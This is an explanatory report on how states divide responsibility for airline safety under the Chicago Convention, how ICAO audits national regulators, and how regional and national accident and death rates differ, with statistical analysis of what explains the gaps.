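# Uneven aviation safety oversight across countries and the tools used against it

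## Who is responsible for the safety of an airline that flies abroad?

Aviation safety oversight is a state's work to ensure that its airlines, crews, aircraft and airports meet common international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets those standards but leaves the checking to its members. Each country has a civil aviation authority that licenses and inspects the airlines based there, and an airline relies on that regulator's approval wherever it flies. A passenger who boards in Paris or New York may therefore depend on inspectors thousands of kilometres away. Some authorities do this job thoroughly, but others have too few inspectors, laws that predate modern aviation, or no means of making airlines fix the problems inspectors find. In response, the United States rates other countries' regulators, and the European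 Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts.

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, divides responsibility for aircraft and airlines among states. Governments signed it on 7 December 1944, and it came into force in April 1947.

### One flight, three states

Suppose an airline licensed in country A flies a leased aircraft, registered in country B, to country C.

Country A is the state of the operator. Its authority issues the air operator certificate, which a company needs to run commercial flights. Before issuing it, the authority must confirm that the company has a competent organisation, trained crews, usable manuals and proper maintenance arrangements. A's inspectors must then keep checking flights, training records and maintenance for as long as the airline operates, and they need the power to stop it from flying.

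Country B is the state of registry. An aircraft has the nationality of the country where it is registered, and it can be validly registered in only one country at a time. B issues the certificate of airworthiness, certifying that the aircraft is fit to fly, and must make sure it stays fit. Article 32 also requires the pilots to hold licences that the state of registry has issued or validated, so a captain with a licence from A needs B to accept it before flying B's aircraft abroad. If the aircraft operates far from B, B's inspectors may seldom see it. Article 83 bis allows B to transfer some of its duties to A by agreement.

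Country C decides whether to let the flight in and on what terms, but it has approved neither the airline nor the aircraft. Once the aircraft lands, Article 16 entitles C's officials to search it without unreasonable delay and to inspect the certificates and other documents it must carry. They can see whether the papers from A and B are in order and whether a tyre is bald. C relies on A and B for the rest, because its officials cannot reconstruct, in the time between two flights, how A trained the crew or how B's engineers judged the last heavy maintenance check.

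### The right to refuse

C's power to refuse comes from Article 1 of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (8th ed., 2000), under which every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a scheduled international service may enter a state's territory only with that state's permission and on the terms of that permission. Charter flights may enter without asking first under Article 5, but C can attach conditions if they pick up or set down paying passengers.

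Governments usually arrange permission for scheduled services in bilateral air transport agreements, which often include a safety clause. Part of the standard American clause appears in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's overview of how it assesses foreign regulators. Under this clause, either government may request consultations about the other's safety standards. If the other government does not correct a problem within a reasonable time, the first may withhold, suspend or limit permission for that country's airlines. In urgent cases, it may act before any consultation.

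Article 33 restricts C by obliging it to recognise the certificates of airworthiness and crew licences that B has issued or validated. Without such a rule, an airline would need a fresh set of approvals for every country on its network. C has this duty only if the requirements behind B's certificates are at least equal to ICAO's minimum standards. Article 33 does not mention the air operator certificate, which A issues, but Annex 6 to the Convention, the part of ICAO's standards that covers the operation of aircraft, sets the same condition for recognising it.

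Refusing all of a country's airlines takes one more step. An authority without trained inspectors cannot know whether its airlines meet the minimum, whatever its rulebook contains. Its certificates are therefore poor evidence that they do, and C can decline to rely on them without having found a fault in any single airline. This is an inference from the article, which literally refers to the *requirements* under which a state issued a certificate. A government defending its airlines could argue that its written rules match ICAO's and that C need look no further. The FAA takes the broader view. It tests whether a foreign authority actually inspects and enforces, and failure in a single element of oversight is enough for the lower of its two ratings. The broader view is more sensible, since a state can copy another's aviation rules in weeks.

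Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the international one. The notice lets C see where A or B departs from the standard and judge whether their certificates still meet the minimum, but it does not oblige any state to accept the departure. This system relies on self-reporting, and an authority that lacks the staff to inspect its airlines probably also lacks the staff to compare its own practice with ICAO's annexes. ICAO has therefore sent auditors to check states' practices since 1999.

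### What a working regulator consists of

The auditors judge a state by eight "critical elements" of oversight. The table pairs each element with a failure. Most of these failures come from a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, which lists the problems that ICAO (2026) found most often in the oversight of airports.

| Critical element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | The law gives the authority no power to suspend or cancel a certificate. |
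| 2. Specific operating regulations | The state has never turned ICAO's standards into national rules. |
| 3. State system and functions | No unit in the authority has the task of certifying airports, or the unit cannot keep qualified staff. |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Inspectors have no training programme. |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Inspectors have no handbook or checklists to work from. |
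| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval | The rules require a certificate, and airports operate without one. |
| 7. Surveillance | The authority issues a certificate and has no plan for inspecting the holder again. |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | An inspector records a fault, and the authority has no procedure for making anyone correct it. |

The same elements apply to airlines. If an inspector finds that some of an airline's pilots have missed their regular simulator checks, but those pilots are still flying passengers a month later, surveillance has worked and the eighth element has failed.

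ICAO groups the first five elements under "establishment" and the last three under "implementation", and results differ between the two groups. At the end of 2024, the weakest element worldwide was the resolution of safety issues, at 57.14 per cent, followed by surveillance at 63.07 and qualified personnel at 63.21, according to a progress report by ICAO (2025). The pattern is sharper in Africa, where the average is 76.7 per cent for legislation but 37.7 per cent for the resolution of safety issues, according to *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation from the African Airlines Association (AFRAA). If Article 33 were read to cover only written rules, states would therefore be tested on what they do best.

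### Audits and scores

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme covers eight subject areas, including aircraft operations, airworthiness, personnel licensing and accident investigation. In each area, auditors work through a standard list of questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory. The 2024 list for airports has 153 questions. A state's effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, as the South African law firm Deneys explains.

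Nigeria provides a worked example. African Pilot (2026), an aviation magazine, reported that the country had 53 unsatisfactory answers on airports in its 2023 audit, and that its preliminary score in that area after a follow-up visit in April 2026 was 95.16 per cent. The figures fit a list of 124 applicable questions:

- 2023: (124 − 53) ÷ 124 = 71 ÷ 124, or about 57 per cent
- 2026: 118 ÷ 124, or about 95 per cent

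By this calculation, Nigeria had corrected 47 of its 53 failures. Its overall score, which pools the questions from all eight areas, rose from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent.

Every question counts equally in such a percentage, so a missing job description lowers a state's score as much as a missing inspection programme. Two states with the same score may therefore have quite different problems. The score also describes the regulator, not the accident record, and how closely the two are related is a separate empirical question.

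The follow-up visit to Nigeria was a "coordinated validation mission", in which ICAO's experts check whether a state has corrected the failures that an earlier audit found. ICAO can validate the evidence for simpler matters, mostly in the first five elements, remotely. Because both kinds of check cover mainly old failures that the state reports as fixed, they are much more likely to raise a score than to lower it. New audits lower scores more often. Of those that ICAO carried out between 2022 and 2024, 25 raised the state's score, by an average of 11 points, and 17 lowered it, by an average of 17 points. A regulator can evidently get worse between audits, and people outside it may not notice until the next one.

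ICAO completed 15 audits in 2025, and at that pace a full round of the 187 states it has audited would take more than twelve years. Some published results are even older than that. In the table of airport scores that ICAO drew up in April 2026, North Korea has 84.25 per cent from an audit in 2008, well above New Zealand's 72.66 per cent from July 2025. These audits are too far apart for the scores to show that North Korea now oversees its airports better. Serkan Simitcioglu, the new head of the audit programme, said in its newsletter, ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), that there was "a clear need to explore" time limits on old results, but ICAO has made no decision.

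By late June 2026, seven states had also obtained postponements of audits due that year, and security conditions had delayed visits to Cuba and Iran. An advisory group had earlier recommended that ICAO respond to requests for postponement in stages, first formally demanding information and then, if appropriate, issuing a public safety warning. ICAO reports that the latest edition of its audit manual addresses this.

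### The results

In July 2026 ICAO put the world average for 2025 at 69 per cent, up from 67.71 per cent a year earlier. Personnel, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues were still the weakest areas. Scores varied widely between states. Of the 187 audited states, 133 had reached 60 per cent by the end of 2024, leaving 54 below it. A results poster from ICAO (2025) shows 86 at 75 per cent or higher. ICAO had never audited six member states: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

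Sub-Saharan Africa scores about nine points below the world average. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, put the average for 46 states there at 60.34 per cent, against 69.46 per cent worldwide and a global target of 75 per cent, IT-Online reported in April 2026. An AFRAA presentation puts Africa as a whole at 62.2 per cent but lists Côte d'Ivoire at 93.78 per cent. Nigeria is now above 90 per cent, so a country's region is a poor guide to how well its regulator performs. Scores vary more within Asia and the Pacific than between any continents. On airports, the region averages 64.26 per cent, about a point below the world figure, but its members range from 0.93 per cent in Micronesia, where the result dates from 2010, to 100 per cent in Singapore.

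Work on the failures proceeds more slowly than their discovery. During 2025 the programme identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to ICAO.

### Significant safety concerns

A low score alone does not trigger a significant safety concern, which is a separate ICAO warning about a state. By ICAO's definition, a concern arises when a state allows the holder of an approval, such as an airline, to keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, resulting in an immediate risk to international aviation. It means that the state's oversight is insufficient, though ICAO cautions that it does not necessarily point to a deficiency in any particular airline, aircraft or airport.

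Russia is the best-known case. On 15 June 2022 ICAO notified its members of a concern about aircraft that Russia had placed on its own register while they were still on another country's. Two countries then claimed to be the country of registry (B in the three-state flight), and the validity of the certificate of airworthiness was in doubt. Russia had 90 days to correct the problem before the warning became public, according to an Assembly paper published by ICAO (2025). It did not, and it was still on the list at the end of 2024.

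That list then held nine unresolved concerns in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. This is the latest full count. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* (2025) records one new concern during 2025 but gives no total, and AFRAA counted three African states with open concerns in May 2026. That same month, ICAO completed a validation mission to Bhutan, which it does when it has enough information to suggest that a state with a concern has solved the problem. The number may therefore now be slightly higher or lower than nine.

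### What ICAO cannot do

ICAO does not license airlines, and it cannot withdraw a licence issued by a member state or bar an airline from a market. In the Russian case its Council, the governing body of 36 states, called on Russia to stop infringing the Convention. The trade publication AviTrader reported that if Russia did not comply, the Secretary General would report the infractions to all member states and the Council would put the matter before the Assembly. Both steps come from Article 54 and only inform other governments.

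The Convention comes closest to a ban in Article 87, part of its chapter on disputes. If the Council decides that an airline is defying a final ruling in a dispute between states, every member must keep that airline out of its airspace. This is not a routine response to a bad audit, and even here the members would have to enforce the exclusion themselves.

ICAO borrows many of its auditors from national authorities, and it acknowledges that its audit programmes have come to depend more on voluntary contributions of money and staff. When auditors find a significant safety concern, ICAO shares the detailed findings with all member states, in its words "to facilitate any actions that they may deem necessary to ensure safety". C's government then decides whether the flight from A may still land there.

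## How much do accident rates differ between world regions?

Over the five years to 2025, African airlines had about seven times as many accidents per flight as the world average, and North Asian airlines had about a seventh as many. These figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in 2025. The table combines IATA's accident rates with the regional fatality risks in its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), all per million flights.

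| Home region of the airline | Accidents, 2025 | Accident rate, 2025 | Accident rate, 2021–2025 | Fatality risk, 2025 | Fatality risk, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 7.86 | 9.37 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 4 | 2.74 | 2.26 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| North America | 16 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
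| Europe | 11 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| North Asia | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| World | 51 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

"Africa" here excludes North Africa, which shares a row with the Middle East. The Commonwealth of Independent States consists of Russia and several other former Soviet republics, and North Asia is mostly China.

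### What the two measures count

IATA counts an event as an accident when a commercial aircraft suffers major structural damage or someone dies. Damage counts as major if repairs cost more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's hull reserve value (roughly what the aircraft is worth), whichever is lower. Most of these accidents kill nobody. In 2025, eight of the 51 were fatal, and the most common kind was the tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway.

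IATA calculates fatality risk by adding up the share of people on board killed in each accident and dividing the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills 40 of 80 people counts as 0.5, and so does one that kills 5 of 10. Africa's fatality risk in 2025 was 2.19 per million flights. Over about 0.89 million flights, that means the shares added up to about 1.95, about the same as two crashes that each killed almost everyone aboard.

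Africa's five-year accident rate is about seven times the world figure, and its fatality risk is about fifteen times the world figure, so its accidents are also deadlier on average. African airlines' greater use of turboprops, which worldwide have more accidents per flight than jets, may explain part of both gaps.

### How few events lie behind the rates

The number of flights behind a rate follows from the count: seven accidents at 7.86 per million means that African airlines made about 0.89 million flights in 2025. With so few accidents, luck matters a great deal. If accidents happen independently of one another and at a steady underlying rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. It gives a 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying rates that fit reasonably well with the observed count:

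- Africa: 7 accidents fit an expected number between 2.8 and 14.4. Divided by 0.89 million flights, that is about 3 to 16 per million.
- North America: 16 accidents fit an expected number between 9.1 and 26.0. Divided by 9.5 million flights, that is about 1.0 to 2.7 per million.

The intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the two regions is very unlikely to be due to chance. African airlines made about 9 per cent of the two regions' combined flights, so at equal risk they would be expected to have had about two of the 23 accidents. The probability of their having seven or more would then be about 1 in 400.

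Africa's apparent progress is much less certain. Its accidents fell from eleven in 2024 to seven in 2025, and its rate fell from 12.13 to 7.86 per million flights, on nearly the same number of flights. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, nearly half the time. The five-year average is a better guide, since it covers about 40 accidents and has an interval of roughly 7 to 13 per million. North Asia's single accident in 2025 is consistent with any underlying rate up to about 0.9 per million, so that year alone cannot show that its airlines are safer than those of the Middle East.

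Fatality risk is even less stable, because it depends on the few accidents that kill people. Africa's rose from zero in 2024 to 2.19 in 2025, the highest of any region, while its accident rate fell by a third. North America's five-year figure of 0.04 corresponds to about two lost aircraft, both in 2025 and weighted equally: a PSA Airlines passenger jet that collided with a helicopter in Washington, and a UPS freighter that crashed on take-off in Louisville, Kentucky.

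### What else moves the figures

The $1 million damage threshold has not changed since 2005, so because of inflation, some damage that would have cost less than that to repair twenty years ago now counts as an accident. IATA therefore argues that safety has improved more than its accident rates show. The alternative test, 10 per cent of the aircraft's value, affects regions differently. A $300,000 repair counts on an old turboprop worth $2 million, but not on a new jet worth $50 million. Regions with older, cheaper fleets may therefore record more accidents for the same repair costs.

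Revisions to accident data can also look like changes in safety. IATA originally published 30 accidents for 2023, a rate of 0.80. After changing its accident criteria and updating its data, it now gives 42 accidents and a rate of 1.16 for that year. The 2025 rate is 65 per cent higher than the original 2023 rate, but 14 per cent higher than the revised rate, which is the like-for-like comparison.

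The rates exclude aircraft under 5,700 kg and all piston-engined aircraft. They therefore leave out many of the small planes that serve remote airstrips, and do not measure how dangerous that kind of flying is in any region. Records are also poorest in Africa, which has the highest accident rate. Investigators had completed reports on only 19 per cent of the accidents that happened there between 2019 and 2023, compared with 63 per cent worldwide.

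A single crash can account for most of a year's deaths. Air India flight 171 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026). Those 241 people made up 61 per cent of the year's onboard deaths in IATA's count. The crash hardly shows in Asia-Pacific's fatality risk, which ignores aircraft size and was 0.15 in both 2024 and 2025.

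### How ICAO counts

ICAO published its own figures for 2025 in July 2026. It reported many more accidents than IATA but half as many fatal ones.

| | IATA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Scheduled and charter, passenger and cargo | Scheduled commercial flights only |
| Basis for regions | Home of the airline | Place of the accident |
| Accidents in 2025 | 51 | 85 |
| Rate per million flights | 1.32 | 2.2 |
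| Fatal accidents | 8 (7 in 2024) | 4 (10 in 2024) |
| Deaths | 394 on board | 387, including people on the ground |

IATA counted slightly more fatal accidents in 2025 than in 2024, while ICAO's count fell by more than half. Neither count is wrong, but reports on whether flying became safer that year depend on which one they use.

Europe illustrates why ICAO counts more accidents than IATA. ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) lists 25 accidents in its European region, or 2.70 per million departures, while IATA counts 11 for European airlines, or 1.30 per million. Fourteen of ICAO's 25 were encounters with turbulence, ground-handling accidents or evacuations, which can injure people without doing costly damage to the aircraft. ICAO's region also has 55 states, including Algeria and Russia, so its list includes the crash of a Russian Antonov that killed 48 people. That was the only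 fatal accident on the list, and IATA assigns it to the Commonwealth of Independent States.

ICAO's regional accident rates vary as much from year to year as IATA's. In 2016 it recorded one accident in Africa on 0.9 million departures, or 1.2 per million, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation. The rate for Asia and the Pacific was 1.8, and a second accident would have raised Africa's rate above that. In 2021 western and central Africa had the world's highest rate, at 10.67 per million, according to the foundation's summary. The worldwide death rate varies just as much. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) gives 17 deaths per billion passengers for 2023, and the rate then rose to 65 in 2024 and 78 in 2025.

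### Barnett's estimates by country

Regional averages combine very different countries, such as South Korea and Myanmar in IATA's Asia-Pacific. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead groups countries by level of development and uses periods of five to ten years to reduce the effect of chance. In 2017, for example, more than four billion passengers boarded scheduled flights and only eight died in accidents, according to Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*. That year alone would suggest that deadly crashes had almost vanished everywhere.

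His numerator is passenger deaths on scheduled flights, taken mostly from the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database. His figures for passengers carried come mainly from World Bank data, which originate with ICAO. The deaths include those from deliberate attacks, which have little to do with how well a regulator inspects airlines. He assigns each crash to the airline's home country, but Barnett (2013) reports in *Moving Up* that assigning it to the country where it happened would give nearly identical results.

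In *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, Barnett (2010) sorted countries into three groups. The traditional rich countries, such as Canada and Japan, were the safest. The "advancing" countries came next, and had either recently reached that standard of living, like Singapore, or were industrialising quickly, like Brazil and China. The rest were the less developed countries. Safety differences within each group were small enough to be due to chance, but those between groups were far too large for that, so the world average described hardly any country.

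Barnett used to measure death risk per flight, the chance of dying on a flight picked at random. This is essentially the calculation behind IATA's fatality risk. It has the advantage that a jet hitting a mountain counts as the same safety failure whether it is full or two-thirds empty. But more passengers travel on large aircraft, and aircraft in fatal accidents carried fewer passengers than average: 62 in 2008–2017, against 102 on all scheduled flights, according to Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*. Risk per flight therefore overstated the danger to the typical traveller, so Barnett changed to death risk per boarding, which is passengers killed divided by passengers carried.

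He redrew the groups based on the same data. China had one death per 79.6 million boardings, a far lower rate than in other advancing countries, and the eastern European countries had no deaths. He moved both into the lowest-risk group. The table uses the new groups from 2008 onwards.

| Period and measure | Lowest-risk countries | Advancing countries | Less developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
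| 2000–2007, per flight | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–2017, per flight | 1 in 24.3 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–2017, per boarding | 1 in 33.2 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2018–2022, per boarding | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 2.2 million |

The last row comes from Barnett's 2024 paper with Jan Reig Torra, as summarised in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The row's figure for less developed countries follows from their finding that the risk there was 36.5 times that of the lowest-risk group. All these estimates are averages over every scheduled flight in a group, and may not hold on a route where airlines from several groups compete.

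### Has the gap narrowed?

Worldwide, the risk of death from flying fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade.

The advancing countries have shared fully in this. Their risk per flight was seven times that of the rich countries in 2000–2007, but by 2018–2022 their risk per boarding was about the same as the lowest-risk group's. That parity depends on very few crashes, however. The two groups together had 153 passenger deaths in those five years, 123 of them in the crash of a China Eastern jet in 2022. Air India 171 alone killed more people on board than died in both groups over that period, and Barnett counts India among the advancing countries, so his next estimate for them will probably be a good deal worse.

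The risk of death per boarding in the less developed countries was about 28 times that of the lowest-risk group in 2008–2017 and 36.5 times in 2018–2022. The increase may be chance, because the safest countries have so few crashes, but there is no sign that the ratio has narrowed. The absolute gap has nearly halved, from about 0.8 to 0.44 extra deaths per million boardings. This gap is more relevant to a passenger deciding whether to fly, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether the less developed countries are catching up with the safest ones.

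Barnett's regrouping of countries accounts for part of the ratio. With the original groups, risk per boarding in 2008–2017 was 22 times as high in the less developed countries as in the rich ones. Moving China and eastern Europe raised the ratio to 28, because the lower groups lost their strongest performers and the top group's results improved. When a country that has caught up is moved to a higher group, its progress no longer counts in the results of the group it left.

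The trend also depends on the measure used. Per flight, the risk in less developed countries was one in 800,000 in both 2000–2007 and 2008–2017. Per boarding, it fell by two-thirds from its 1998–2007 level of one in 400,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*. The periods do not quite match, but one would expect this difference if larger aircraft in these countries had become much safer and smaller ones had not. Barnett put the risk in these countries in 2008–2017 at about the level of the safest countries 40 to 50 years earlier.

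## Does weak government oversight explain the difference?

Weak oversight probably causes part of the gap between Africa's accident rate and the world's, but nobody has measured how much. African airlines also fly more turboprops than others do, and many use airports with poor equipment, difficult terrain or violent weather. Their home countries are poorer, and some of the airlines are badly managed. Any of these differences could raise the accident rate even if the regulator did its job well.

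The explanations also overlap. A poor country can afford fewer inspectors, radars and new aircraft, so it could have both weak oversight and frequent accidents even if inspections had no effect. Inspectors prevent accidents mostly by making airlines train their pilots and repair their aircraft, so a study that compares only equally well-managed airlines leaves out much of the effect that oversight is supposed to have.

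### Aircraft type

Aircraft type is the easiest explanation to test, because IATA publishes separate accident rates for jets and turboprops. In 2025 African airlines had two jet accidents, or 3.59 per million flights, and five turboprop accidents, or 14.96 per million. They therefore made about 0.56 million jet flights and 0.33 million turboprop flights. Turboprops made 37 per cent of their flights, compared with just under 10 per cent worldwide. If each type had crashed at its world rate, the result would have been:

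- Jets: 0.557 million flights × 1.03 = 0.57 accidents
- Turboprops: 0.334 million flights × 4.08 = 1.36 accidents
- Together: about 1.94 accidents on 0.891 million flights, or 2.2 per million

The actual rate was 7.86 per million, and the world rate was 1.32. The mix of aircraft therefore explains about 13 per cent of the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because the probability of seven or more accidents when 1.94 are expected is about 1 in 260. The five-year averages give the same expected rate of 2.2 per million, while the actual rate was 9.37.

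Aircraft type matters more for deaths. All of Africa's fatality risk in 2021–2025 came from turboprops, but African jets made only about two and a half million flights, too few to conclude much from their zero fatality risk. If African jets and turboprops had each matched the world fatality risk for their type, Africa's overall risk would have been about 0.36 per million flights, three times the world figure of 0.12. The actual figure was 1.83, about five times as high as that estimate.

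Two categories describe a fleet only crudely. A new ATR 72 and an Antonov An-26, for example, both count as turboprops. The African aircraft that had accidents in 2025 included an An-26 and a DHC-5 Buffalo, both transports designed in the 1960s. A breakdown by model and age might explain more of the gap.

The calculation may also overstate the effect of aircraft type, since the turboprop accident rate depends partly on who flies these aircraft and where. Among IATA's member airlines, turboprops had 1.16 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, closer to the members' jet rate of 0.78 than to the world turboprop rate of 3.70.

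American data raise the same difficulty. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang report that the death risk per flight in 1987–1996 was 1 in 2 million on US commuter airlines flying propeller aircraft and 1 in 7 million on US domestic jets. They caution that flying conditions may account for the difference. One of the commuter accidents, for example, was a runway collision at a rural airport with no air traffic control or commercial jet service. The rules also differed, since the government tightened its requirements for small commuter aircraft only in 1995.

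### Airports, terrain and weather

When an airline from a rich country flies to a poor one, it brings its own crew and maintenance, and its home regulator remains responsible for it. But it uses local runways and air traffic control and flies through local weather. If its risk rises on such routes, local conditions are a likely cause. Barnett has compared airlines on routes between rich countries and the rest of the world in several periods. The table gives the death risk per flight.

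| Period | Airlines from rich countries | Other airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1996, jets | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 2000–2005, jets | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 2000–2014 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2.5 million |

The first row comes from the study with Wang, the second from Barnett (2006), and the third from Barnett (2015), both in *World Airline Safety*.

Across all their routes in 2000–2005, the death risk per jet flight was 1 in 13 million for airlines from rich countries and 1 in 1.5 million for airlines from developing ones. The difference disappeared on the routes both groups flew, because the rich countries' airlines did much worse there than elsewhere. In 1987–1996, the risk was 1 in 5 million on jet flights between rich countries and about eight times as high on flights between rich and developing countries, even for airlines from rich countries. Barnett and Wang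 suggest that "relatively difficult flying environments" endanger every airline that flies in them.

The comparison rests on few crashes. In 1987–1996, the fractions of passengers killed in each crash on the shared routes added up to 4.03 for airlines from rich countries and 4.98 for the others, on about 2.5 million and 3 million flights respectively. If these were four and five crashes that killed everyone aboard, the data would be consistent with the other airlines having anywhere from about a fifth to about five times the risk of the rich-country airlines. A sizeable difference is therefore possible, but not one as large as the thirteenfold gap between the two groups' overall records in those years. Some of the crashes also had no apparent connection with the kind of country involved.

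Selection is another problem. An airline from a poor country that flies to Paris or Tokyo is probably among its country's best, with more money, newer jets and foreign officials checking its aircraft. Its record provides little evidence about a small domestic operator inspected only by a weak national authority.

Barnett warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. A national death rate combines long-haul jets with propeller flights to small airstrips, so it is a poor guide for a traveller choosing between two airlines on the same route.

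The same-route results weaken the case against the airline's home regulator, but poor oversight in the country where it lands could still be a factor. The state responsible for the difficult airspace also certifies the airports and supervises air traffic control there. ICAO's two African regions both averaged about 55 per cent for airport oversight in 2024, against 66 per cent worldwide, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

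According to IATA, airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents worldwide in 2025, and in several cases rigid obstacles near runways made the outcome worse. The share may be higher in Africa, since runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, were among the most common accidents there. But better airport facilities would have to prevent 72 per cent of Africa's accidents to bring its accident rate down from 7.86 to the 2.2 expected from its aircraft mix.

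### Income and culture

Richer countries generally have safer airlines, but income is an unreliable guide to safety. In 2000–2007 the advancing countries were far less safe than the rich ones, although they came close to them in income or life expectancy. Barnett wondered whether culture explained the gap. In surveys by the sociologists Geert Hofstede and Gert Jan Hofstede, the advancing countries scored almost the same as the poorest ones on deference to authority, which could discourage a co-pilot from challenging a captain. The two groups also had similar scores on individualism, which might help a crew improvise in an emergency.

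The next five years undermined that idea. The advancing countries' risk per flight fell by a factor of 3.3 in 2008–2012, much faster than one would expect a national culture to change. South Korean airlines, whose cockpit culture had drawn particular suspicion, had no passenger deaths in that period.

Eastern Europe improved even more. In 1987–1996, airlines from five of its countries had a death risk of 1 in 400,000 per flight, about the same as the developing world as a whole. For 2008–2017, Barnett recorded zero deaths for the region. Like China, it became very safe before it became very rich. But newer aircraft, better airports and stricter regulators could each have produced such gains, and death rates alone cannot separate their effects.

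### Audit scores and deaths

If oversight matters, states with higher ICAO audit scores should have fewer accidents. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO reported this pattern in the early 2010s, saying its scores were "shown to correlate with accident rates". But wealthier states can afford better oversight, so a simple correlation does not show whether oversight or wealth explains the difference.

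*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) found that states that complied with more of ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates. The link remained statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation industry. The journal version, *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015), used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than a simple random process would produce. It also found that fatality rates were associated with national income and population. Both publications come from one research project, so neither independently confirms the other.

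This is the most direct evidence that oversight matters beyond income, but one crash of a full airliner can dominate a country's deaths for a decade. Barnett considers statistical tests based on numbers of deaths "all but useless" for that reason. Even a sound association would not show how many accidents a country would avoid by raising its score, because countries that comply with ICAO's rules may also maintain their runways and attract better-run airlines. Adjusting for income does not remove those differences.

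*Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, is a broader study that does not rely on audit scores. It covers airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and controls for their financial health. Airlines had better safety records if their home countries had stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. This is indirect evidence that oversight matters, because a country that enforces its laws well probably also has a capable aviation authority, but the study did not measure that directly.

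Airlines also had more accidents when their directors were less qualified or held too many other posts, and fewer when their chief executives had served for a long time. The evidence on profits is less consistent. Khadivar and colleagues cite a 1986 study that found no significant relationship between profits and accident rates, and later studies that found profitable airlines safer. One proposed explanation is that airlines take the most risk when they are just short of a profit target, because a small cut in safety spending may then be enough to reach it.

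ICAO supports its audits with a before-and-after comparison. It takes the lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999, before the programme could have had much effect, and multiplies it by the traffic of later years. The actual number of fatal accidents has fallen well below that projection. ICAO credits the audits together with better technology and other measures, but the comparison doesn't include a group that went without audits. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before the audits began, so a projection that holds the accident rate at its 1990s level would make almost any later programme look successful.

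### Airlines on the safety registry

IATA runs its own audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), of how airlines manage their operations and keeps a registry of those that have passed. In January 2026 the registry listed 450 airlines, which account for about 80 per cent of the flights in IATA's data. Registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for unregistered airlines. Over five years the rates were 0.92 and 2.40.

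These figures do not show that the audit prevents accidents. An airline that already trains its crews well and keeps good records has more reason to apply and a better chance of passing. The registry would therefore contain safer airlines even if no airline had changed anything because of the audit.

The two groups also fly different aircraft. Turboprops made at most 45 per cent of the unregistered airlines' flights in 2025, although IATA describes these airlines as flying mainly turboprops. The unregistered airlines made about 8.2 million flights that year, while turboprops made only 3.7 million across all airlines. If turboprops did make 45 per cent of the unregistered airlines' flights, applying the world accident rate for each aircraft type would give about 2.4 accidents per million flights, close to the actual 2.55. Aircraft type could then account for nearly the whole difference. The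 actual turboprop share must be lower, because some registered airlines also fly turboprops.

The contrast is much greater within Africa, where IATA compares its own members with other airlines. Almost all IATA members worldwide are on the registry. In 2025, African members had 1.60 accidents per million flights, and other African airlines had 22.62. These rates and the regional total imply one accident in about 630,000 flights by members and six in about 270,000 flights by non-members. Even if the non-members had flown only turboprops, their rate would have been more than five times the world turboprop rate.

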